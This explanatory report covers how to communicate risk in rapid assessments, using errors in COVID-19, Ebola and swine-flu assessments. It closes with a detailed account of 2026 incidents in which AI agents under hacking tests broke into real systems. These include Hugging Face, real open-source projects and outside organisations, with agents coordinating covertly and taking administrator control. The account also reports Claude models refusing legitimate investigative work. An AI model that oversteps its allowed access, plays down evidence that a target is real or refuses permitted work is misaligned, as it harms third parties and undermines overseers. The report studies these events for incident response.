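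*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) also found, in an experiment with 1,202 people, that numbers, with or without words, worked better than words alone. Neither result comes from ministers in a crisis, but many ministers have no more training in these scales than the public does.

Participants in the study by Wintle and colleagues had the most trouble with "unlikely", which is a problem for anyone who has to warn about improbable disasters. "Rare" may be no better. The systematic review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* found that people took it to mean a 10% risk on average.

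Many analysts dislike numerical probabilities because numbers suggest more precision than the evidence can support. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether numbers distort the judgement of national security professionals. Those who read numerical estimates became less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering information. But when participants produced estimates themselves, they were more overconfident if they used numbers. An institute can reduce false precision by giving a range, but it also has to train its assessors.

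That training matters because overconfidence is common among officials. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study by Jeffrey Friedman, covers about 2,000 officials. They came from over 40 NATO allies and partners, and their more than 60,000 judgements tended to be overconfident, The Japan Times (2025) reported. Several military colleges have since added Friedman's training to their core courses, according to Olson's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). An institute can find out whether its own assessors are overconfident only by scoring their past forecasts.

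Words also leave more room for persuasion than numbers do. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, ran two experiments in which people described numerical estimates to others. In one, academics described research findings to government policymakers. The people giving the descriptions used vague language strategically when they had an incentive to persuade. A developer whose model may have been stolen has such an incentive, so an institute should ask it for probabilities and the reasons behind them, rather than accept a statement like "We consider misuse unlikely".

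### How a risk matrix can put threats in the wrong order

Assessors can state likelihood and consequences clearly and still lose information when they combine the two in a risk matrix. Tony Cox set out the best-known criticisms of these matrices in 2008. According to Talbot's (2018) summary, a matrix can give very different risks the same rating and can even rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

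The matrix in the Gulf CDC's *Technical Guide for Rapid Risk Assessments of Acute Public Health Events* can produce this error. The Gulf CDC is the shared public health agency of six Gulf states. Suppose an AI institute uses its matrix with WHO's probability bands, and treats disruption at fewer than 10 hospitals as minor, at 10 to 99 as moderate, and at 500 or more as severe. It then assesses three invented threats from a stolen model:

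| Threat | Probability | Hospitals disrupted | Matrix rating | Probability × hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password theft | 96% | 5 | Moderate | 4.8 |
| Ransomware | 60% | 90 | Low | 54 |
| Attack on a shared supplier | 6% | 500 | Moderate | 30 |

The matrix rates password theft above ransomware, although ransomware would disrupt about 11 times as many hospitals on average. An official might reasonably worry most about the supplier attack, since losing 500 hospitals at once could overwhelm the whole health service. It is hard to make a similar case for password theft.

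In this example, the more damaging threats are less probable, as they often are in real life. Eight to Late (2009), a personal blog that works through Cox's proof, explains that a matrix can then do worse than ranking the threats at random.

Talbot, a consultant who defends matrices, accepts that they can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced or biased. The best argument for keeping them is that assessors rarely have good numbers in the first hours. WHO warns that a calculation based on poor data can be less scientific than a well-structured judgement in words. That seems reasonable for a single event. But if several incidents need the same staff, officials should compare the estimated probabilities and consequences directly, even if the estimates are rough.

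### Three ways to write the same warning

Suppose a developer reports that an intruder may have copied a model that is good at finding software flaws. An institute might send the minister this:

> The stolen model could pose a serious threat to hospitals, and officials are monitoring the situation closely.

"Could" is compatible with a 1% chance and a 90% chance. The statement covers no particular period, and almost nothing that happened later could prove it wrong. A shorter version is more useful:

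> The risk to hospitals is moderate.

A risk rating commits the institute to a judgement and can trigger the response officials have agreed for that level. But the minister can't tell from it whether an attack is likely or would only be serious if it happened, or whether the rating might soon change.

The Gulf CDC has a template that deals with most of these problems. Its assessors give a time frame and an overall risk level, then state their confidence in the likelihood and the impact separately, with a reason for each. Adding a probability range and the finding that would change the judgement gives a statement like this:

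> Over the next 30 days, the risk to hospitals from the copied model is moderate. An attack that disrupts at least ten hospitals is highly unlikely (10–20%). The consequences would be major, because hospitals would have to cancel operations and divert ambulances. Confidence in the likelihood is low, because the developer doesn't know whether the intruder copied all the weights. Confidence in the consequences is moderate, because hospitals have experience of similar attacks. The developer will finish checking its network logs by noon tomorrow. If the logs show a complete copy, the probability will rise to 25–35% and the risk level to high. If they rule out a complete copy, the probability will fall below 5% and the risk level to low.

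The figures in this example are invented, but they must be consistent. The assessors think there is an even chance that the intruder has a complete copy. They put the chance of such an attack at about 30% if the intruder has one and close to zero if not. This gives an overall chance of about 15%, the middle of the range they give the minister. The calculation also shows that the estimate depends most on whether the intruder has a complete copy. If the assessors learned from the logs that the intruder has one, their estimate would double, possibly within hours.

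*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability. Officials may read "highly unlikely" as advice to stand down, but they probably wouldn't read "a 15% chance of disruption at ten hospitals" that way.

### When a low risk still needs attention

Suppose an institute rates two incidents as low risk and gives each a 5% chance of causing serious harm. In the first, testers know the model well, the developer has accounted for every copy, and nobody expects further evidence to change the estimate. In the second, there is a 10% chance that criminals have a complete copy of the model. The probability of serious harm is 50% if they do and close to zero if they don't, which averages to about 5%.

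Assessors rate the well-understood incident as low risk with high confidence. Officials can return to routine monitoring and send most of the team to other work. More investigation would take time without changing what they do.

The uncertain incident is rated low risk with low confidence, so the most useful response is to find out whether the copy is complete. Officials should press the developer for its logs, keep a small team on duty and set a time for the next assessment. Meanwhile, they can take precautions that require little effort and are easy to reverse, such as asking hospitals to install overdue security updates early. Shutting down the model for all its users would be hard to justify at 5%, but officials could prepare to do so in case the logs show that the copy is complete.

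If confidence is low because experts disagree about what criminals could do with the model, waiting until morning may bring no new evidence. Officials would do better to choose measures that make sense whichever experts are right.

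## How have rapid outbreak assessments gone wrong?

Outbreak agencies have made mistakes in rapid assessments that range from a misprinted word to a projection almost thirty times too high. The best-documented ones fall into five groups:

| Error | Example | Time until correction |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical mistake | WHO printed the global risk from COVID-19 as moderate instead of high | 3 days |
| Treating missing evidence as evidence of safety | ECDC rated the COVID-19 risk to Europeans as low in February 2020 | About 2 weeks |
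| Rating the present when readers need the future | British officials called the COVID-19 risk to individuals low | 6 weeks |
| Slow upgrading | WHO declared an international emergency over Ebola in August 2014 | 4½ months |
| Overstatement | Britain planned for up to 65,000 deaths from swine flu in 2009 | 7 weeks until the first cut |

A forecast can turn out wrong without being a mistake. If assessors give each of ten outbreaks a 10% chance of spreading, at least one probably will spread. In the cases below, though, the assessors had evidence that should have led them to a different rating, or they chose wording that misled their readers.

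### A misprint in the main rating

On 22 January 2020, WHO rated the new coronavirus as a very high risk in China and a high risk regionally and globally. Its public reports of 23, 24 and 25 January mistakenly gave the global risk as moderate, and WHO corrected the rating on 26 January. WHO said in a footnote to its *Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) that it had used the right rating for its own actions, its advice to countries and its briefings to the Emergency Committee, the outside experts who advise on declaring an international emergency.

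The first wrong report came out on the day WHO decided against declaring an emergency, so readers could easily have thought the "moderate" rating was the reason. The correction also caused confusion. Medical Xpress' *Confusion as WHO corrects China virus global risk level* (2020) explained that the higher rating didn't mean WHO had declared an emergency, which it didn't do until 30 January.

The misprint probably did little harm, since the committee had the correct rating. But three days was a long time in an outbreak where confirmed cases more than doubled between 26 and 28 January, from 2,026 to 4,593. WHO later corrected the text, so its report of 25 January now gives the right rating, with a note about the original error.

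### No evidence of spread

On 9 January 2020, ECDC published its first assessment of the virus, *Pneumonia cases possibly associated with a novel coronavirus in Wuhan, China*. ECDC couldn't rule out the virus reaching the EU, but it judged the likelihood to be low because there was no indication that the virus spread between people and nobody had found a case outside China.

The first reason depended on the Chinese authorities' statement that they could not document any spread between people. They were still tracing contacts, so they might not have found it yet. Some scientists took the news from Wuhan more seriously. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he had been alarmed by a report from about 8 January by the city's health authority.

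ECDC had put its staff on alert, but on 14 January it returned to routine monitoring because it saw no clear evidence of sustained spread between people. The European Court of Auditors (2024), which checks how EU bodies perform, found that ECDC reversed this decision a week later. By then China had confirmed that the virus spread between people. France confirmed the EU's first cases on 24 January.

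ECDC made a similar mistake on 14 February, with more evidence available. By then it knew of 44 cases in the EU, its close partners and Britain, 21 of them infected locally. In ECDC's *Outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus 2 (SARS-CoV-2)* (2020), it reasoned as follows:

- Health authorities could link every known case to a cluster that began with a traveller.
- The virus was therefore very unlikely to be spreading in the wider community.
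- The impact of sustained spread would be moderate to high, but its probability was very low.
- The risk to the population was therefore currently low.

The first statement only weakly supports the second. Doctors were mainly testing people who had travelled to an affected area or met a known case. Someone who caught the virus from a stranger in a supermarket would probably not have qualified for a test, so finding no unlinked cases was weak evidence that there were none. ECDC noted that mild cases could easily go undetected during the flu season, when many people have the same symptoms. It described its uncertainty as considerable but still based the rating on the cases that countries had found.

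In February, ECDC treated the answer to "Is the virus spreading in the community?" as "no". The answer was arguably "unknown", which should have raised the risk level under ECDC's own method.

A week later, Italian doctors found an outbreak in Lombardy that they couldn't trace to China. Investigators later concluded that the virus had spread through much of southern Lombardy before anyone found the first case.

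Britain had the same problem. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, limited testing and poor surveillance meant decision-makers didn't realize how far the virus was spreading undetected. The health department made this worse by giving misleading assurances.

### Low today, high next month

ECDC's February rating described the risk "currently", but governments needed to know the risk over the next month because staff needed weeks to order equipment, expand laboratories and clear hospital beds.

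The same document had most of what readers needed to look further ahead, but an official who read only the headline rating would have missed it. ECDC estimated that each infected person would infect two or three others, and that symptoms took five or six days to appear. If each round of infection took about six days, a single missed case could lead to between 32 and 243 new infections in the fifth round, one month later. ECDC also judged the virus capable of sustained spread and advised governments to review their pandemic plans.

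Britain tried to separate the risk to the country from the risk to individuals. On 30 January, the UK Chief Medical Officers raised the national risk from low to moderate so that the government would plan for a wider outbreak, but said they did not think the risk to individuals had changed. Two weeks later, Public Health England still described the risk to the public as moderate and the risk to individuals as low, according to the University of Wolverhampton's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020).

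Both ratings could be correct, because a resident of Manchester was unlikely to catch the virus that week and the government still had good reason to prepare. But few readers would guess that "risk to the public" meant the need for planning and "risk to individuals" meant the chance of infection now. Neither statement gave a probability or a period to make the difference clear. The chief medical officers didn't raise the national level to high until 12 March.

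In March, ECDC switched to a better question by assessing what might happen "in the coming weeks". Knowing the chance of running out of beds by April was more useful to hospital managers than knowing the chance that a member of the public had the virus that day.

### Ratings that rose too slowly

The European ratings rose in small steps. On 22 January, ECDC expected some imported cases but little onward spread (*Outbreak of acute respiratory syndrome associated with a novel coronavirus*, 2020). Its rating reached "moderate to high" on 2 March, when it counted 2,199 cases in Europe (*Outbreak of novel coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, 2020). Ten days later, it saw a high risk that hospitals would run out of capacity (*Novel coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-2019) pandemic*, 2020).

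| Date in 2020 | ECDC's judgement | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Low likelihood of the virus reaching the EU | All 59 known cases were in Wuhan |
| 22 January | Moderate likelihood of imported cases, low likelihood that they would infect others | China had confirmed spread between people |
| 14 February | Low risk to the population | The EU, its close partners and Britain had 44 cases |
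| 27 February | Low to moderate risk | Italy had found the Lombardy outbreak |
| 2 March | Moderate to high risk | Europe had 2,199 cases |
| 12 March | High risk of hospitals exceeding capacity | Italy had been in national lockdown for three days |

The European Court of Auditors found that ECDC updated its assessments about every ten days in early 2020. That would be quick for many diseases, but an epidemic that doubles every three days grows tenfold in that time. ECDC also took ten days after the discovery of the Lombardy outbreak to raise its risk rating to "moderate to high".

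Part of the problem was organisational. ECDC's emergency plan gave one manager the power to decide, but in practice the manager often had to consult the whole emergency management team, even about operational matters. Eleven people held the post between January 2020 and June 2022.

Ministers can also receive a weaker version of scientists' concerns. Woolhouse told the British inquiry that the minutes of SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, did not convey how serious and urgent the situation was in January and February. He knew that some members were very worried, according to NHS Providers' *Covid-19 public inquiry module 2 week 3*. Minutes usually record what a group can agree on, so they are a poor way to convey a minority's alarm.

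Governments can also be slow to act on good advice. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry praised SAGE for giving high-quality advice very quickly, but criticised the government for not giving SAGE clear objectives. By 13 March, it was clear that Britain had several times more cases than earlier estimates suggested. The government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The inquiry concluded that the government should have locked down a week earlier, which modelling suggests would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July.

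WHO was probably slower to raise its risk assessment for Ebola in West Africa than for any other outbreak in recent decades. Guinea reported the outbreak in March 2014. At the end of that month, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called its geographical spread unprecedented. A WHO spokesperson disagreed, saying the outbreak was still relatively small. Both descriptions were accurate, but the geographical spread was the better guide to what came next, because each new location needed its own team to trace contacts and isolate patients.

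Reported cases fell in April, partly because some families were hiding patients from health workers. The drop seemed to support the calmer view. In June, the charity said the epidemic was out of control, but WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, when it knew of almost 1,800 suspected and confirmed cases and more than 900 deaths. An independent panel later found the delay unjustifiable.

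### Worst cases that never came

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 550,000 reported Ebola cases by 20 January 2015. It multiplied this figure by 2.5 to account for unreported cases, giving a total of 1.4 million. By that date, the two countries had reported about 19,000 cases.

The CDC had estimated that cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days and extended the trend by almost five months. Over that long a period, a small error in the doubling time leads to a large error in the forecast. In 145 days, cases would grow about 150-fold if they doubled every 20 days, and about 800-fold if they doubled every 15 days.

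The CDC's projection of 1.4 million cases assumed that nobody would change their behaviour and no further help would arrive. The CDC also published a second scenario, in which 70% of patients received care in places where they were unlikely to infect others and the epidemic almost ended by the same date. Its director said at the time that he didn't expect the worst figures to come true, but news reports concentrated on the 1.4 million figure.

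The figure was a useful argument for sending help quickly but a poor forecast. Liberians were already changing how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, and new cases in Liberia began to fall before most of the foreign treatment centres opened.

The 2009 H1N1 swine flu pandemic shows how hard it is to judge an outbreak's severity. In April 2009, Mexico City reported 59 deaths among 854 people with pneumonia, about 7%. But that count left out mild cases, and British researchers later put the fatality rate in England at about 0.026%.

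In July 2009, Britain's "reasonable worst case" for planning was 65,000 deaths from swine flu. Officials cut it to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October, and the eventual total was 457. The problem was that the public heard a large number without a probability attached, and many people took it as a prediction. The figure wasn't a mistake just because it was too high, since a worst case is supposed to exceed the likely outcome.

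WHO's pandemic scale measured only how widely a virus had spread. When WHO declared an H1N1 influenza pandemic on 11 June 2009, the scale therefore reached its highest level for a disease that was mild in most patients. This led critics to accuse WHO of exaggerating the danger, although its separate assessment, that the pandemic would be moderately severe, was reasonable.

### Assessments that held up

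WHO rated the global risk from COVID-19 as high on 22 January 2020, when almost all known cases were in China. A misprint gave a different rating, but the real one proved correct within weeks.

ECDC also did well to explain what its judgement depended on. On 26 January, ECDC's *Outbreak of acute respiratory syndrome associated with a novel coronavirus, China* (2020) rated onward spread from an imported case as unlikely if hospitals followed infection-control rules, but warned of a very high risk if they detected the case late. Detection was late in Lombardy, where the outbreak came to light four weeks after the warning. A government that took the warning seriously had a reason to widen its testing during those weeks.

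Low risk ratings have also been right. In 2014 European and American agencies judged that Ebola was unlikely to spread widely in their countries. One nurse in Madrid and two in Dallas caught it from patients, and hospitals contained each cluster.

In late 2024, the Democratic Republic of the Congo faced an outbreak that was harder to assess. On 29 November, it alerted WHO to an unexplained illness in Panzi, a remote area about two days' drive from Kinshasa. By early December, 406 cases and 31 deaths had been reported, many of them among young children, and some newspapers were calling the illness "Disease X".

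On 8 December, WHO rated the risk as high for the affected communities, moderate for the country, and low for the region and the world. It listed influenza, malaria and measles among the possible causes and said malnutrition could be making patients sicker. On 27 December, it reported that laboratories had found a combination of malaria and common respiratory infections, which malnutrition had made more dangerous.

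Finding the explanation took four weeks, but the separate ratings for each area were useful from the start. Local clinics needed help whatever the cause, and other countries had little reason to close their borders. The rating was partly lucky, since a new virus could have produced the same early reports. But the assessors kept looking for a diagnosis and didn't treat an unknown cause as proof of a global threat.

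### Why nobody can say how accurate these assessments are

No outbreak agency appears to have published a systematic score for its rapid assessments, although WHO's 2012 manual recommends evaluating them so that later assessors can learn from mistakes. Agencies often publish several versions of an assessment for one disease, which could be compared. WHO reached the sixth version of its global mpox assessment in February 2026 and published a second one for chikungunya in May, four months after the first. But WHO's public list gives only the date and area of each assessment, so finding out how often the risk level changed requires opening every document.

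Many of the ratings would be impossible to score anyway, because it isn't clear what outcome would prove "currently low" wrong, or by when.

How exaggerated WHO's swine flu warnings look also depends on which death count they are compared with. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, while later estimates of the true toll for the first year ranged from about 150,000 to 575,000.

The public record also over-represents failures, because governments hold inquiries after disasters but rarely after an assessor correctly rates a rumour as low risk. WHO's 113 assessments in 2017 received far less scrutiny than a few weeks of work on COVID-19, so nobody can estimate an error rate from the famous cases.

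Hindsight makes past judgements look worse than they were. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events. Those who were told the ending thought it had been more likely than those who weren't, and they were mostly unaware that knowing it had affected them. People reading ECDC's 14 February assessment today know about the outbreak in Lombardy, but a fair reviewer would judge the assessment by the evidence available on that date. ECDC's reasoning still has a gap by that standard, because its staff knew that mild cases could go undetected.

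Reviewers can also get the timing wrong. ECDC had rated the risk as low to moderate by 27 February and as moderate to high by 2 March, but the European Court of Auditors stated that it didn't give the low-to-moderate rating until early March. This error makes ECDC look slower than it was, though the auditors' broader criticism stands.

Successful control measures cause the most difficult problem. Suppose assessors correctly give each of ten outbreaks a 70% chance of spreading if nobody acts. Officials act, the chance falls to 20%, and two of the outbreaks spread. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between each forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and averages them. Lower scores are better:

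(2 × 0.3² + 8 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.41

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would score 0.25. The assessors gave accurate warnings and officials used them well, but the assessors still score worse than that person.

One solution is to make separate forecasts for what happens with and without action. ECDC's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) pandemic* rated the risk of widespread transmission as moderate with effective measures and very high with insufficient ones. Officials can see from this how much their decision matters. But only one of the two situations can happen, so the other forecast can't be tested directly.

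Reviewers can judge a forecast of what would have happened under a different decision only by comparing places that acted at different times or by using a model. The British inquiry's figure of 23,000 deaths comes from such a model, and nobody can check it directly because Britain did not lock down a week earlier. The figure is strong evidence that delay led to more deaths, but weaker evidence for the exact number.

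### Errors that would carry over to AI incidents

An AI institute would be especially likely to treat missing evidence as evidence of safety. Suppose assessors think there is a 50% chance that an intruder has copied a model's weights, and the developer then finds no sign of it in its logs. If copying would show up in the logs 95% of the time, the probability falls to about 5%. If it would show up only 30% of the time, the probability is still about 41%. The developer could truthfully say "we have found no evidence of theft" in both cases, so assessors need to ask how likely it would have been to find evidence if a theft had occurred.

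In an AI incident, assessors would depend on the developer for information, much as the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) depended on China in 2020. According to RTÉ, ECDC told EU auditors that China had released some important information, such as the number of infected health workers, only after intense media reporting.

The trajectory of an AI incident would be even harder to judge. In an outbreak, assessors can often estimate a growth rate from the case count. After a theft of model weights, there might be no visible harm for a month while the thieves look for hardware, then many attacks in a day. Officials could therefore infer little about the following week from the absence of attacks so far. If a model acted outside its instructions, the whole event could be over before a second assessment was ready, even if officials updated their assessment daily.

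Overstatement is also a serious danger, because there are few past incidents to compare with a frightening scenario. If testers find that a model can break into a simulated hospital network, an official may hear that hospitals are about to fail. As with the Ebola projection, the most prominent figure could depend on assumptions that few people read. A false alarm could also make officials take the next warning less seriously.

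Tired people will be copying ratings between documents and could easily make clerical errors. With only hours to decide, officials might act on a miscopied rating before anyone corrects it.

An institute would struggle to learn from its past assessments even if it kept good records of them. If it warned hospitals about a stolen model and no attack followed, it might never find out whether the warning had worked or the thieves had failed to get the model running.

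## What was known, and when, in the AI incidents of 2026?

Several AI incidents from the summer of 2026 left a public record detailed enough to compare what people knew on a given day with what they learned later. In each case, AI models went beyond the limits of a test and acted against real computer systems. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Agents under test at AISI tried to trick real people into accepting malicious code. Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into several organisations' systems, and that one of these break-ins had happened about seven months earlier.

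### How the facts about Hugging Face emerged

By 16 July, Hugging Face had disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had already removed the intruder and told law enforcement agencies. It had found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public, but it was still checking whether the agent had reached customers' data.

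Hugging Face didn't know which model had carried out the attack. It mentioned that the attacker might have used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both possibilities suggested that a person was misusing a model, and both were wrong. Assessors who list possible explanations should leave some probability for one they haven't listed. A confident wrong guess could also have been dangerous. Schneier (2026) argued in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

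On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the breach at Hugging Face had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and staff traced it to a test of models' hacking ability. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and warned the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the breach. Willison explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident.

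OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July. Its models, running with reduced safeguards, had been looking for the answers to the test. By 23 July the White House was reportedly monitoring the incident, but the FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

Many basic questions were still open. Arnold and Llerena asked whether there had been earlier warnings and whether any of the harm was continuing. On 29 July, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, was still asking when OpenAI had noticed. Most of the answers came from the two companies, and one came from the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

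| Question open on 23 July | Answer | Published | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the attack begin and end? | 9 July and 13 July | 27 July | Hugging Face |
| Did the agents reach customers' content? | Five datasets, apparently linked to the test | 27 July | Hugging Face |
| Did they enter other services? | Yes, through four accounts on four services | 28 July | OpenAI |
| What was the unnamed model? | A research prototype not meant for release | 28 July | OpenAI |
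| When did OpenAI notice? | 19 July, six days after the attack ended | 26 August | OpenAI |
| Were there earlier warnings? | Yes, from late May | 26 August | OpenAI |
| Were the models still running? | Staff reported them shut down by 23 July, then found another version on 29 July | 26 August | OpenAI |
| How many agents attacked Hugging Face? | About 700 | 26 August | METR and Redwood Research |
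| When did the FBI learn of the breach? | Still unclear on 29 July | – | – |

Hugging Face ended the intrusion on 13 July by cutting network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. But OpenAI's tests continued for six more days, and agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. An assessor who called the incident "contained" on 16 July would have been right only about Hugging Face, because the models were not yet contained. Assessors should therefore state which systems are safe and whether anyone has found and stopped the source.

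OpenAI had seen warning signs before the attack began. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that in late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to a hacking test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they decided not to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. Staff rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

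The leaders of the 5 July response weren't aware of the message board, although another team had seen signs of it in May. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Hugging Face had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its security tools produced several signals during the attack, but staff were slow to connect them.

Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they gained administrator-level access to several clusters in less than 13 hours. A team that updated its assessment once a day could have missed the whole escalation.

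Hugging Face used AI in its investigation to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job it said would usually take days. It first tried Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to an open-weight model on its own servers. A government institute would need to choose and test such a model before an incident.

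While stopping the attack, Hugging Face was also lucky enough to recover some of the agents' own logs from a machine they had taken over elsewhere. Without those logs, its reconstruction would have been much less complete.

Later corrections made some parts of the incident look less serious and others more serious. On 28 July, Reuters reported that the agents had also accessed systems at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Hugging Face clarified the next day that the agents had used an unsecured service belonging to one of Modal's customers, and that Modal's own infrastructure was intact.

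The reported number of attacking agents rose from one or two in earlier accounts to roughly 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Hundreds of agents that share their discoveries pose a different hazard from one persistent agent, so an assessor would have had to reconsider both the description of this attack and the likelihood of further ones.

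The incident lasted either five days or about two months, depending on which events count as its start. In September, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) carried a Reuters report that agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May. OpenAI had already described some May activity on Hugging Face, but said it had no evidence that this was connected to the July breach.

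### AISI as subject and assessor

AISI's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, while its agents were trying to solve a simulated hacking challenge. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes and found that one agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

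Over the following hours and days, they checked all 122 runs with automated scans and expert review. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI notified GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and contacted other affected parties. It published its account on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

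The behaviour occurred in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, and for Mythos 5 alone in nine of 43, or 21%. These rates aren't reliable estimates of the chance of such behaviour, though a minister might easily read the 8% that way. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured some tasks, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't solve them within the rules. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed.

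AISI said it could not yet estimate how likely such behaviour was in other conditions. It also could not say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional test, and it described the evidence on this as mixed. It was still checking its past tests for similar behaviour, so it could not rule out earlier cases.

Extracts from AISI's technical report in Willison (2026) show that, while the agent was still active, a member of the public warned on GitHub that the code was malicious. The warning may have come before AISI's own alert.

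AISI could act quickly because it controlled the machines and had complete transcripts, but it was also judging its own conduct. It did disclose that it had no live monitoring of these tests and that its staff had been slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

AISI was more generous to itself in its overall description, saying it had uncovered the behaviour in "a controlled evaluation", although the agents had contacted real people. It also said that the severity was greater than it had anticipated. Willison thought the attacks were entirely unsurprising, given the internet access and the missing filters. An outside assessor might have put more weight on that criticism. AISI planned an independent review by METR, but the two had not yet agreed on its scope when AISI published its account.

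### Anthropic's search through old tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber security tests that day after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By 24 July, it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April.

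Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environments. On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered. It reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

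In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set included a fourth break-in, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, the rate was about one in 12. The two figures measure different behaviour under different conditions, but an official who saw only one could badly misjudge how common the problem was.

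Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, which had appeared to believe the real systems were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their written reasoning. It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

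Some of the evidence came from an experiment in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and gave it clearer signs that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions didn't change much, and it stopped only when the signs were unambiguous.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that a newer research model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When researchers later reran that case, the model usually kept attacking.

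These corrections affect what officials should do. If a wrong setting was the main cause, securing the test environments would deal with most of the risk. If models also play down signs that a target is real, a similar incident could happen wherever an agent has internet access and a task that involves hacking. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It also says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to publish quickly. Publishing early was reasonable, but Anthropic should have marked its statement about the models' beliefs as low-confidence.

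In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one, a model submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders. Anthropic took about two months to detect the tip and report it to the police.

### Slow detection and slow disclosure

The delays before detection varied far more than the delays after it:

| Incident | Start to detection | Detection to containment | Detection to notifying those affected | Detection to first public account |
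|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, at Hugging Face | About 2 days | Apparently the same day | 3 days, by public notice | 3 days |
| Hugging Face breach, at OpenAI | 11 days | Began within 6 hours | 1 day | 2 days |
| AISI's tests | 3 days | 1 hour | Within 7 days | 7 days |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | About 3 months for the earliest | Tests stopped the same day | 3 days | 6 days |
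| Anthropic's fourth incident | About 7 months | The run had ended long before | By September | By September |
| Anthropic's false police tip | About 2 months, including notice to the police | – | – | Published in October |

Anthropic's main problem was slow detection. If it had published its first three incidents on the day it found them, the public would have heard about the April one only six days sooner, still about three months after it happened. Countries are often slow to detect outbreaks too.

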